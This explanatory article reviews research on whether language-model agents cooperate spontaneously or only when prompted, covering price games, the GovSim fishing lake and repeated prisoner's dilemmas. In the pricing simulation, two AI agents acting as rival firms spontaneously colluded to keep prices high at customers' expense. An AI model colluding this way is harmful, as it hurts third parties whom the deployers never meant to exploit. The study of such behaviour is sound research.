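# Do Language Models Cooperate Spontaneously or Because They Are Prompted To?

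## Cooperation, prompting and the games used to test them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also work as agents, programs that act over many steps on someone's behalf and often have to deal with other agents. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing how these models behave in social dilemmas, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. A party cooperates by taking the action that benefits the group but leaves that party somewhat worse off, and defects by taking the selfish action. Many studies report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model cooperates. The studies disagree about how much models cooperate and about whether the cooperation comes from the model or from the prompt, the text the experimenter gives it.

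Two studies that did not tell GPT-4 agents to cooperate got very different results. *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) placed its agents in a number-guessing contest, a price competition between two firms and a crowded evacuation, and reported that cooperation emerged. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave its agents a shared lake, pasture or river to manage, and the resource lasted the full twelve months in only 6.7% of runs.

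Wu and colleagues used gpt-4-0314 and Piatti and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, which are different snapshots (fixed, dated releases) of GPT-4. Their tasks and standards of success also differed. Wu and colleagues looked for movement towards cooperation, such as guesses that drew closer together as the players talked. Piatti and colleagues checked whether the resource was still there at the end, so a group of agents could easily pass one test and fail the other.

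Tests of newer models have not settled the question. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), sums up the literature by calling language models "surprisingly cooperative" in games that reward self-interest, based largely on older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, and all six always defected when they played the plain game once.

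### The two standard games

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the simplest social dilemmas. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does, so game theorists call it the dominant move. Column's position is the same, so two players who each follow this reasoning get 1 apiece, when they could have had 3 apiece by cooperating.

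Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A player who switches alone to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The exact numbers matter less than their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

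With more than two players, researchers mostly use the public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor a and divides it equally among everyone, including those who put nothing in. Player i ends up with

(e − c_i) + a(sum of c)/N, with 1 < a < N.

The dilemma arises because the multiplier *a* is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, *N*. Each token put in the pot becomes *a* tokens, so the group gains, but the giver gets back only *a*/*N* of a token and loses. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the endowment at 20 tokens and the multiplier at 1.6. With four players under those rules, if all four give everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each gets 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and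 one gives nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and gives 24 to each player, so the givers finish with 24 and the free-rider with 44. A player loses 0.6 tokens for every token given, whatever the others do, so the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

### Playing once and playing again

The games described so far are one-shot, meaning the players choose once and never meet again. In a repeated game, they play several rounds and can respond to earlier behaviour, for instance by defecting after the other player defects. In theory, whether repetition sustains cooperation depends on whether the players know when the game will end.

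Suppose both players know there are exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so it is in effect a one-shot game and both will defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since cooperating then cannot change what happens in round ten, they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, implies that perfectly rational players never cooperate.

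Backward induction needs a known last round to start from. If the game instead continues after each round with probability d, cooperation can be the better choice. Suppose your partner plays "grim", a strategy that cooperates until you defect once and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns you 3 per round, an expected total of 3/(1 − d). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, that is, when the chance of another round is at least one half. Tewolde and colleagues use a random ending for this reason.

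People do not follow backward induction closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Backward induction also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and that the other is equally certain about them. A small doubt can make it sensible to cooperate for a while. So a model that cooperates in round three of ten may have failed to reason backwards, or it may be playing well against a partner who has failed to. Either way, a prompt that gives the number of rounds sets up a different experiment from one that omits it.

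### What "spontaneous" means

In its widest sense, spontaneous cooperation is cooperation without instructions to cooperate. Wu and colleagues narrow this definition to cooperation that agents discover during the interaction because they come to see that it benefits them. They exclude cooperation that comes from a model's prior knowledge or from value alignment, the training developers use to make a model behave as people want. They also exclude cooperation when the prompt contains words that might reveal what the simulation is about, such as "price war".

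Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left goals and norms out of their prompts, but they read the resulting cooperation as a sign of an *inherent* cooperative tendency in the model. They would count a model that cooperates from the first round because its training made it agreeable as a clear case of this tendency, while Wu and colleagues would exclude it.

The strict definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can see directly whether an agent discovered cooperation or was already inclined to cooperate. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on timing. In their simulations cooperation grew gradually, whereas agents explicitly told to cooperate agreed almost at once. That is some evidence of discovery, though I would expect the same pattern from agents that were willing to cooperate all along and needed a few rounds of talk to settle on which number or price to choose.

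The word "spontaneous" has a third use in research on people. David Rand and colleagues used it in 2012 to describe giving on a first impulse, before reflection. The closest equivalent in a language model is an answer given without written reasoning, although the analogy is loose. Researchers can prompt an ordinary model to reason before it answers, while a reasoning model is trained to do so. The prompts of Piatti and colleagues ask each agent to think step by step before it decides how much to take, so any restraint the agents show follows reasoning, even though the prompts don't tell them to show restraint.

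### How a prompt can produce cooperation

Elicited cooperation is cooperation that appears because the prompt tells the model to cooperate, frames the game in a particular way, assigns the model a character or supplies a line of reasoning. The natural comparison is a neutral prompt, which states the rules and payoffs but neither recommends nor discourages cooperation.

The bluntest method is to tell the model to cooperate. Wu and colleagues added lines such as "you must cooperate with other players" to see how far behaviour would move from their baseline. They also tried assigning an uncooperative persona with orders to act selfishly. Tewolde and colleagues list prosocial personas among the common ways of making models more cooperative.

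Framing changes the story around a game but not its payoffs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari that presented games as, for example, diplomatic relations or interactions with a casual friend. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story and showed little grasp of the underlying game, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded more to the game's structure.

A stated goal is easier to overlook, because it reads like part of the rules. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues designed their instructions to avoid priming the agents towards either cooperation or greed. Yet the fishing prompt, without instructing the agents to cooperate, gives every fisherman the goal of optimizing his income "in the long run over many months" and mentions that the fishermen can use their conversations to negotiate. Even a purely selfish agent with that goal has a reason to spare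 the lake. The prompt also includes an example in which five fishermen take 30 tons from a lake of 90 and the stock recovers fully, so an agent that copied the example would fish sustainably.

Other prompts encourage defection. *CoopEval*'s summary of findings refers to models "instructed with selfish goals", so the models' uniform defection in one-shot games is weaker evidence of what they would do if given no goal. The template for a three-player public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has slots for the agent's personality, the probability that each opponent has a certain personality, and the number of rounds. It also sets the goal of maximizing one's personal payoff, so a model that defects under that prompt may only be following instructions.

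Finally, a prompt can supply the reasoning. In one condition, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month, with the correct amount filled in. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "universalization" means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The sentence didn't recommend an action, but it helped the resource last longer. However, it both drew the agent's attention to the group and gave it the result of a calculation it might have got wrong.

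### Unable or unwilling

Cooperative ability is the capacity to work out and sustain a cooperative outcome when trying to. Cooperative disposition is the tendency to choose cooperation when free to do otherwise. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction. Their dispositions include altruism, selfishness and spite, and their capabilities include negotiating and making credible commitments. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates agents' inclination to cooperate from their access to the preconditions for cooperation. These preconditions cover more than ability, since a capable and inclined agent may still have no way to contact the others.

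In the lake game, behaviour alone does not settle which of the two is missing. Five fishermen share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles at the end of each month, up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. An agent that takes 20 tons may be greedy, or it may have divided 100 by five to get what looks like a fair share and missed that five such shares empty the lake.

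Piatti and colleagues think most of the collapses in their simulations happened because the models lacked the skill to sustain the resource. They tested the models separately on how the resource changes over time and on calculating a sustainable catch, and models with higher scores also kept the resource alive for longer. The correlations are strong, but the models differ in much besides arithmetic, including how their developers trained them to behave.

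Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to measure cooperation and competence separately. Ten copies of a model had twenty rounds to complete tasks, each of which required information that other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sending information, so this was not a social dilemma. The prompt told all of them to cooperate and maximize total revenue, so any cooperation was prompted. In one condition, the software made all the requests, and the agents only had to decide whether to answer them. In another, the software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished work. The researchers compared the results of each condition with a ceiling, the number of tasks that a simple, fully cooperative program completed.

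OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the ceiling when the software did the sharing and 15% when o3 had to do it. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 26% when the software did the sharing and 86% when the model had to do it. When the models had to do everything themselves, o3 reached 17% and Gemini 31%, and their failures look similar from those totals alone.

The separation is imperfect. The smaller o3-mini reached 50% of the ceiling when it handled everything and answered about 95% of the requests it received, but it fell to 17% when the software made the requests. Simple unwillingness to share does not explain that drop well. Perhaps the automatic requests, which went to every holder of every missing piece, affected the result in some other way.

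Some cases fit neither category. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played a repeated game where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People tend to take turns. GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking when asked, but kept choosing its own preferred option every round. Its coordination improved when the prompt had it predict the other player's move before choosing. This is a coordination game, not a social dilemma, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has decided against a cooperative solution just because it can describe that solution and then does something else.

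### Why the source of cooperation matters

The company that trains a model usually does not write the prompts used when the model is deployed. A business that sets up a purchasing agent writes its own prompt, and so does the supplier whose agent deals with it. If models cooperate only when a prompt encourages it, cooperation between the two agents depends on what each business wrote. Tewolde and colleagues object that prosocial prompting relies on well-meaning users or providers to include it. A disposition to cooperate learned in training might carry over to untested prompts, though a line about maximizing profit might be enough to override it.

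Anwar and colleagues expected agents to have little training experience with other agents, and so to rely on what they learned in pretraining and on the prompt. Ordinary capability tests would not reveal the resulting behavior. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that agents from different providers could be interchangeable in an auction but produce quite different outcomes when negotiating or managing a shared resource. Its data on the most advanced models are limited to one trial per condition.

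More cooperation is not always better. In Wu and colleagues' pricing simulation, two agents acting as competing firms learned to cooperate by keeping prices up at their customers' expense. Nobody had told them to collude, so a company that deployed such an agent could check its own prompt and find nothing wrong with it.

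## Simulations in which agents talk and are not told to cooperate

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Piatti and colleagues used the word "cooperate" in their standard prompts, and both let the agents talk to one another. Much of the difference between their results comes from what the agents stood to gain in each game, which is clearer from the prompts than from the papers' summaries.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

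In Wu and colleagues' first simulation, 24 copies of gpt-4-0314 each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses would average about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and each further step of this reasoning brings the pick closer to 0.

Before choosing, the players hold zero to three rounds of group discussion, speaking in turn and seeing everything said so far. The researchers ran each setting 15 times and measured the variance of the chosen numbers. The variance fell when the players could talk, and in the later rounds most of them wrote lines such as "I agree with the group's consensus". Wu and colleagues count this convergence as cooperation because players who all choose the same number all win.

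Two controls changed the instructions. When the prompt included an order to cooperate, the variance dropped to zero after one round of talk and stayed there in all 15 runs. When it instead included the line "You don't like to cooperate with other players", the numbers stayed far more spread out, however long the discussion. Players given neither instruction fell in between, which the researchers take as a sign that the conversation, not the prompt, produced the agreement.

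The difficulty is that a player wins no more credits by defecting than by going along with the group. According to the prompt, "If multiple players win, each winner gets 100 credits." Suppose all 24 players settle on 33. The target is 22, they are all equally far from it, and each collects 100 credits. If one player guessed 22 instead, the average would be about 32.5 and the target about 21.7. The defector would win alone and the other 23 would get nothing, but the defector's prize would still be 100 credits.

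So nobody has a selfish reason to defect. The game is a coordination game rather than a social dilemma, because the players only have to choose the same option. Splitting one fixed prize among the winners would not have made it a social dilemma. Each player could then gain by undercutting the others, but the group would earn the same amount whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by cooperating.

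The variance can also shrink without any agent considering mutual benefit, if the first speaker names a number and the next 23 go along with it. With Claude 3 Sonnet (claude-3-sonnet-20240229), the variance fell after one round of talk and then rose again, because the players discussed strategy in general terms without settling on a number, and some chose 33 while others chose 66. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was "a different form of cooperation". If both falling and rising variance can count as cooperation, the measure does little to show whether a model cooperated.

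### Two firms setting prices

The second simulation contains a real conflict of interest. Two firms sell the same product and set their prices at the same time in each round. The Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 6. If both charge the cartel price of 8, they earn as much together as they would as one company. Each firm earns more when both charge 8 than when both charge 6, but either can win customers by slightly undercutting the other's price of 8.

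Wu and colleagues ran each setting five times. Each run lasted up to 1,200 rounds but stopped early if the firms colluded for 200 consecutive rounds. The agents knew that the game "spans multiple rounds" but not how many, so they could not reason backwards from a known last round.

Firms that could not communicate began to adjust their strategies after about 200 rounds, and by round 400 their prices had settled near 7. Firms that could talk made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds, and their prices ended up close to 8. The researchers then stopped a pair that had talked for 400 rounds from talking for the next 200, and prices slipped to between 7 and 8. This result comes closest in the paper to showing that talking itself affected prices, since the firms kept their shared history and lost only the ability to talk. Firms encouraged to cooperate also reached the cartel price,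 but faster and with smaller swings.

The standard prompts instructed each firm more than once to maximize its own profit, and the conversation prompt allowed the firms to discuss "any topic that could potentially maximize your profit". Firms in an open-ended game profit most by raising prices together, so a perfectly selfish agent that followed its instructions well would try to do so. This behavior fits the broad definition of spontaneous cooperation, but it isn't evidence that the agents would give something up for others, and it leaves buyers paying higher prices.

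### Leaving a room after an earthquake

In the third simulation, 100 agents have 50 rounds to leave a room with three exits. In each round, an agent has a one-in-five chance to speak to those nearby and reconsider its exit. Wu and colleagues compared silent agents, talking agents, and talking agents with a persona described as selfish and "not willing to help others". The averages over five runs were as follows.

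| Agents out by round | 15 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without talk | 51.2 | 88.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| With talk | 48.8 | 92.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| With talk and selfish persona | 48.2 | 87.4 | 98.0 | 99.0 |

The final gap between the talking and silent agents is 0.2 agents per run, or one agent out of 500. The talking agents were behind at round 15, nearly four ahead at round 30, and level again by round 40. With five runs, differences of this size could easily be chance. The talking agents spread more evenly over the exits, which is some sign that the information was useful.

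The prompt also weakens the claim that this sharing was spontaneous. In it, the researchers told agents they could share "which exit seems to be the best option for a quick escape", and then counted sharing this information as cooperation.

### Does gradual change show learning?

Wu and colleagues use the timing of cooperation to argue that it was not a trained habit, and most of the detail comes from their pricing game. The firms took about 200 rounds to reach the cartel price, and their early conversations avoided prices or mentioned only broad ranges. The researchers conclude that the ordinary agents were learning in context, meaning that they adapted to the history in their prompts while the model itself stayed the same.

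The pricing game is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The prompt gives each firm the formula for its profit, (p − c)q, where p is its price, c its cost and q the amount it sells. It adds that both prices affect q but does not explain how, so no firm could have known at the start that 8 was the best joint price. Even two firms set on colluding from the first round would have had to find it by trying prices and watching their profits. The explicit agreements in the first 30 rounds suggest that the firms were willing to collude early on.

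The firms that never talked to each other are better evidence for Wu and colleagues. Their prices still rose, and an agreeable manner in conversation cannot explain that. A trained concern for people in general doesn't fit well either, because it would have given the agents a reason to keep prices low for buyers. The remaining explanation is some kind of adjustment to past results, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues claim.

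Calling the adjustment cooperation requires more evidence. Wu and colleagues use the word whenever the two prices stay close together and between 6 and 8. Two sellers who each copied the other's last price could meet that definition without any idea of mutual benefit. If one firm had been made to stop matching its partner's price increases, the partner's response would have shown whether it was responding to cooperation or just following the profit figures. Testing a version of the same model without its later training would check more directly whether the behavior comes from trained habits.

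GPT-3.5 did badly in the guessing game, where talk sometimes increased the spread, and its prices in the firm simulation never settled. Wu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of the guessing game on Gemini Pro, which answered 30, and Claude 2, which answered 33. GPT-4 answered 18. The researchers dropped Gemini Pro and Claude 2 because their answers resembled those of GPT-3.5.

That is a strange reason, because 33 was also the most common choice among GPT-4 players who could not talk and among the 61,140 people who played the same game for *The New York Times*. The evacuation test provided a better reason, since the rejected models could not reliably find the nearest exit. Leaving out models that do not understand a game makes sense if the aim is to learn whether cooperation can emerge, but the results then describe only one model snapshot that passed the screening. Wu and colleagues call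 the work a proof of concept and attribute its limited scope to cost, which was $4,900 for the three simulations.

### GovSim's shared lake

Piatti and colleagues call their simulation GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Each month the five fishermen at the lake, all copies of one model, privately decide how much to catch. The agents talk only after the catches become public. The lake collapses if the stock drops below 5 tons. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months, though the agents know only that they should think about "many months". Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Each model had five runs per scenario, or 15 in all.

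The limit is 10 tons each when the lake is full because the remaining fish double every month. If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x in total, next month's stock is 2(h − x). This is at least h when x ≤ h/2, so the agents can take up to half the fish without shrinking the stock. When the stock is 60 tons, the limit is 30 tons in total, or 6 each.

Slight overfishing can empty the lake quickly. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons a month. The first catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 remain, so they empty the lake. Each agent has caught 32 tons in total, whereas taking 10 a month would have brought in 120 over 12 months.

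Unlike in the guessing game, agents still have an incentive to take too much. An agent that takes one ton more than its share of the sustainable catch gains that ton, and the lake has two tons less fish next month. If all five agents share that loss equally, each loses only 0.4 tons. The arithmetic is the same as in a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 2.

GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) did best of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested. It kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, a survival rate of 53.3%. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) in 1. The other ten models never did. Most of the smaller models emptied the lake, the pasture or the river in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units of the resource.

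Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the lake experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and point out that the agents cannot communicate until they have made their first catch, so a group that empties the lake in the first month never gets to negotiate. For the weaker models, GovSim therefore mostly tests a single decision made before any communication.

Results also depended on the story around the numbers. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs and the lake in three, but it ruined the river in the first month every time. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only fish, while the other scenarios link two quantities, such as sheep and grass. That would explain why Opus did worse with the river than with the lake, but not why it did best with the pasture.

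### Removing the talk and adding a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested the four models with survival rates above 10% in a version of the simulation without conversation. The share of individual catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points. They base their claim that communication is critical on this increase.

The effect on survival was much weaker. Groups that could not talk lasted about one month less on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). In the lake scenario, GPT-4o's groups lasted all 12 months with or without talk, although almost a third of their catches were too large when they could not talk. Qwen-110B's lake lasted longer without talk, 10.2 months against 6.6, while Claude 3 Opus's pasture lasted 10.2 months with talk and 2.3 without it. Talk made the agents more restrained, but whether it saved the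 resource depended on the model and the scenario.

More than half of what the agents said was negotiation, and nearly all the rest was sharing information or proposing solutions. Excuses and punishment together made up about 1%. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4 Turbo classified the statements and agreed with a human reader on 72% of a sample. Still, the agents seem to have relied on agreeing to a limit and hardly at all on punishing anyone who broke it.

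That could leave a group open to exploitation. To test this with GPT-4o, Piatti and colleagues let four agents run the resource for three months, then added a fifth. They prompted the newcomer to make money, take risks and break rules, and not to care whether there would be fish in the future. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

That average combines two very different outcomes. With the newcomer present, the lake survived in all five runs. In one example, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and cut back after the others talked to it. The pasture and the river never survived, and they collapsed soon after the newcomer arrived. The experiment also added a line to the existing residents' prompts stating that they cared about their village and its people, so the groups with and without a newcomer differed in more than the presence of a greedy member. If the extra line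 made the residents kinder or more patient, the effect of greed alone could be larger than the measured effect.

### What the universalization sentence supplies

Adding the universalization sentence was the most effective change that Piatti and colleagues made. It raised the average survival time by about four months and the average agent's total by 29 units. The sentence might have made the agents more willing to hold back, or it might have supplied a calculation they had missed.

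For some models, failure to calculate the sustainable catch is a good explanation for overfishing. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Haiku for the largest catch that would keep the lake stable, and told it to assume equal catches, it was right 9% of the time. Without the sentence in their memories, its groups emptied the lake in the first month. With it, they lasted 12 months in all five runs. Having the number was apparently enough for Haiku to fish sustainably, though it may also have treated the sentence as an implied instruction.

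GPT-4o-mini behaved similarly when Curvo and colleagues tested it. The lake lasted one month without the sentence. When the sentence was included, every agent ended with exactly 120 tons and no catch was ever too large, as would happen if everyone took 10 tons every month. The agents seem to have caught the amount given in the sentence.

Llama-3-70B does not fit this explanation. It answered the same question about the lake correctly every time, and 76% of the time without the hint about equal catches. But when asked only how much it would take, it named a sustainable amount in just 4% of cases, and its groups always emptied the lake in the first month. With the universalization sentence, they lasted all 12 months in every run. The sentence gave them a number they could already work out, so they had lacked a reason to calculate it or to act on it. Llama-3-70B was also good at the calculation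 for the pasture, but there the sentence did not extend survival.

Cases like this weaken Piatti and colleagues' evidence that the main problem was a lack of skill. They compared survival time with scores on four short tests, and the "sustainable action" test matched it most closely. Its scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival (R² = 0.92). In that test, a lone agent says how much it would take in response to nearly the same wording as in the first month of the simulation, so the test measures the behavior that the other tests are supposed to explain. The two tests of whether a model could calculate the limit had R² values of 0.76 and 0.82, which is still high for such a mixed set of models.

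Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where trash builds up and the residents have to remove it, but kept the mathematical structure the same. Llama-3-8B lasted two months at the lake and 12 in the house, and GPT-4o-mini went from one month to 12. If difficult arithmetic were the whole problem, the models should have failed in the house as well.

Curvo and colleagues think the models may be more careful when they face a loss, as people often are. A simpler possible explanation is that a model picks a big round number regardless of the task. At the lake a large number means taking too much, while in the house it means doing more of the cleaning, so the same habit could make a model fail the first task and pass the second.

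Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, later changed how the agents reasoned without giving them the number. They ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without letting the agents talk. The added instructions asked each agent to work out whether the others were drawing on the same resource and whether the task called for acting together, dividing something up or taking turns. Average survival rose from 26.5% of the 12 months to 85.2%. Without the step about overlapping claims on the resource, survival was 58.1%, and the agents divided up the resource's full capacity instead of the amount they could take sustainably. With five agents and 100 tons, that gives each agent a "fair share" of 20 tons, which destroys the lake.

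The model could evidently get much closer to a sustainable catch by itself once the instructions directed it to the right problem. But they also steered it towards sharing, so this too is elicited cooperation. *Kant-Q* (2026) builds universalization into the decision rule, without a prompt. It replaces the language models at the lake with simple learning algorithms, and under a rule that gives all agents the same action, each catches the full 120 tons.

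The lake results look more like a skipped step than a refusal to share, at least for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. To test this, one trial could give agents only the number, and another could ask the universalization question without it. In the data-sharing experiments of Yadav and colleagues, explicit instructions about what to do helped the models that lacked competence, while a small payment for sharing helped those that had been holding back. A similar test at the lake could offer a small bonus for restraint. If the bonus worked where the universalization sentence failed, unwillingness would become the better explanation.

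### Why the two studies came out differently

| | Stated goal | Agents know the length | When they talk | Written reasoning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, guessing | Win | Yes, one choice | Before choosing | Brief reasons for the choice | 15 per setting |
| Wu and colleagues, pricing | Maximize own profit | No | Before each price | A strategy, then a bare number | 5 per setting |
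| Wu and colleagues, evacuation | Escape as fast as possible | Yes, 50 rounds | In some rounds, at random | Feelings about each exit | 5 per setting |
| Piatti and colleagues | Optimize long-run income | No | After each catch | Step by step | 5 per scenario |

All four prompts give the agents a selfish goal, but that goal doesn't rule out cooperating in any of the games. Early mistakes do much more damage in GovSim's lake than in a pricing game, where a firm that picks a bad price loses some profit and can try again several hundred times. Wu and colleagues' silent firms needed about 200 rounds before their behavior began to change, and agents that learned at that speed in GovSim would use up all the fish before they changed their behavior.

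The timing of the talk makes cooperation even harder in the lake simulation, where the fishermen choose how much to catch before they discuss the damage. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, players can agree on a number before anyone commits to one, and firms can discuss each price before setting it.

In both studies, GPT-3.5 failed, talk helped, and some agents cooperated without talking, such as the firms that settled near 7 and GPT-4o in the lake simulation. The main difference in reporting is that Wu and colleagues left out models that did poorly in preliminary tests, while Piatti and colleagues included the failures. No game appears in both studies, so they can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the different GPT-4 snapshots.

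### GovSim with models from 2025 and 2026

Curvo and colleagues had a limited budget and ran only the lake scenario, with three runs per setup in the replication. Each retested model passed or failed as it had in the original. Among the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months with no special prompt, and its agents averaged 119.4 of a possible 120 tons.

They also mixed models within one group. One GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents did no lasting harm, because after it took too much in the first month, the others proposed a limit of 10 tons and it complied. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, only one run in three lasted the year. With three, the fish were gone after the first month. Since the first catch comes before the first conversation, persuasion works only if enough of the group starts out restrained. In one exchange, a GPT-4o-mini agent explained its 20-ton catch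 by saying "it might help me get ahead". That sounds like greed rather than bad arithmetic, but the agent wrote it after another agent had complained, so it may have been little more than a plausible excuse.

Two 2026 papers build on GovSim. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses it with GPT-4.1 and other models to study how relationships between agents affect a group, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* adds leaders to a similar shared-resource problem. These changes make their results harder to compare with the 2024 scores.

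*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The lake has the familiar 100 tons and 12 rounds, but each agent needs 7 tons a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings cannot cover that. The five agents together need 35 tons a round, well below the sustainable catch of 50. When agents could talk but not make laws, 72.5% of the 40 runs reached the end with at least one agent left, and 52.5% did so without any agent starving.

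These rates are far higher than the 2024 average. The models are probably better at managing the lake, but the new rule may also have helped. Each agent needs 7 tons, which gives it a modest figure to start from, and agents that starve stop fishing, which leaves more fish in the lake. Nearly half of the groups still depleted the lake or had at least one member starve, even though there were enough fish for everyone.

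Yuan and colleagues' results without talk are much worse. They ran 50 games in each scenario, and the agents without the added instructions lasted on average about five and a half months at the lake, two and a half on the pasture and less than a month and a half on the river. Piatti and colleagues had already seen GPT-4o last the full year at the lake without talking, so a model released in 2026 is not necessarily better at sharing fish than an older one.

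## Economic games played with neutral instructions

In the lake scenario and the pricing game, agents talk, follow a story and do arithmetic over many rounds, so it is hard to tell which of these shapes their behavior. Standard economic games remove most of these factors. A model reads the rules and payoffs, picks one of a few options and sees what the others picked, with no conversation. However, most of the prompts are not fully neutral, because they also tell the model to earn as many points as it can.

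### GPT-4 after a single defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, was one of the first of these studies. It appeared as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published a longer version in 2025. The basic prompt is close to neutral. The researchers told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same player, labeled the actions Option J and Option F, listed the points and asked for a choice, without stating a goal. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not reason in writing first.

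In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, two cooperators get 8 points each, two defectors get 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets nothing. GPT-4 played against a copy of itself, four other models and three simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later one. Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish".

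The word "unforgiving" fits, but "selfish" is harder to reconcile with the rest of their results. GPT-4 never defected against a program that always cooperated, so it earned 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated with its copy in every round, including the tenth, which the prompt identified as the last. A selfish player who reasons backwards from a known ending would not have cooperated. GPT-4 behaved much more like the "grim" strategy, which never forgives a defection.

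GPT-4 scored more by refusing to forgive the program that defected once. It got nothing in the first round, then 10 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. It would have scored 72 if it had gone back to cooperating from round two. The program ended with 10 points instead of 82, so GPT-4's refusal gained it 18 points and lost its partner 72.

Akata and colleagues then varied the information in the prompt. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and cooperate afterwards, it defected in all ten rounds. Perhaps it inferred that it could safely exploit such a partner, or perhaps the announced defection was enough to make it defect. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three. That sentence offers an innocent explanation for the defection without recommending cooperation. The researchers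 took the idea from experiments in which people forgave more readily after being told the same thing.

Changes to the wording had less effect. The researchers swapped the order of the options, relabelled them and stated the payoffs in dollars or coins. GPT-4 and the program that defected once still both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions that used coins. Cover stories, longer games and an explicit goal did not make GPT-4 more forgiving either.

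In another variation, GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. In a test of this version, 195 people each played ten rounds against either it or ordinary GPT-4. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the predicting version, although people's scores were about the same. Some of that increase may have come from the people's own choices, since they react to what GPT-4 does.

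The results against other models and programs are based on very few rounds. Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. The defection rates they report are all multiples of 10%, which is what a single ten-round game would produce. The permanent retaliation persisted across many prompts, but there is much less evidence for the full cooperation between two copies of GPT-4.

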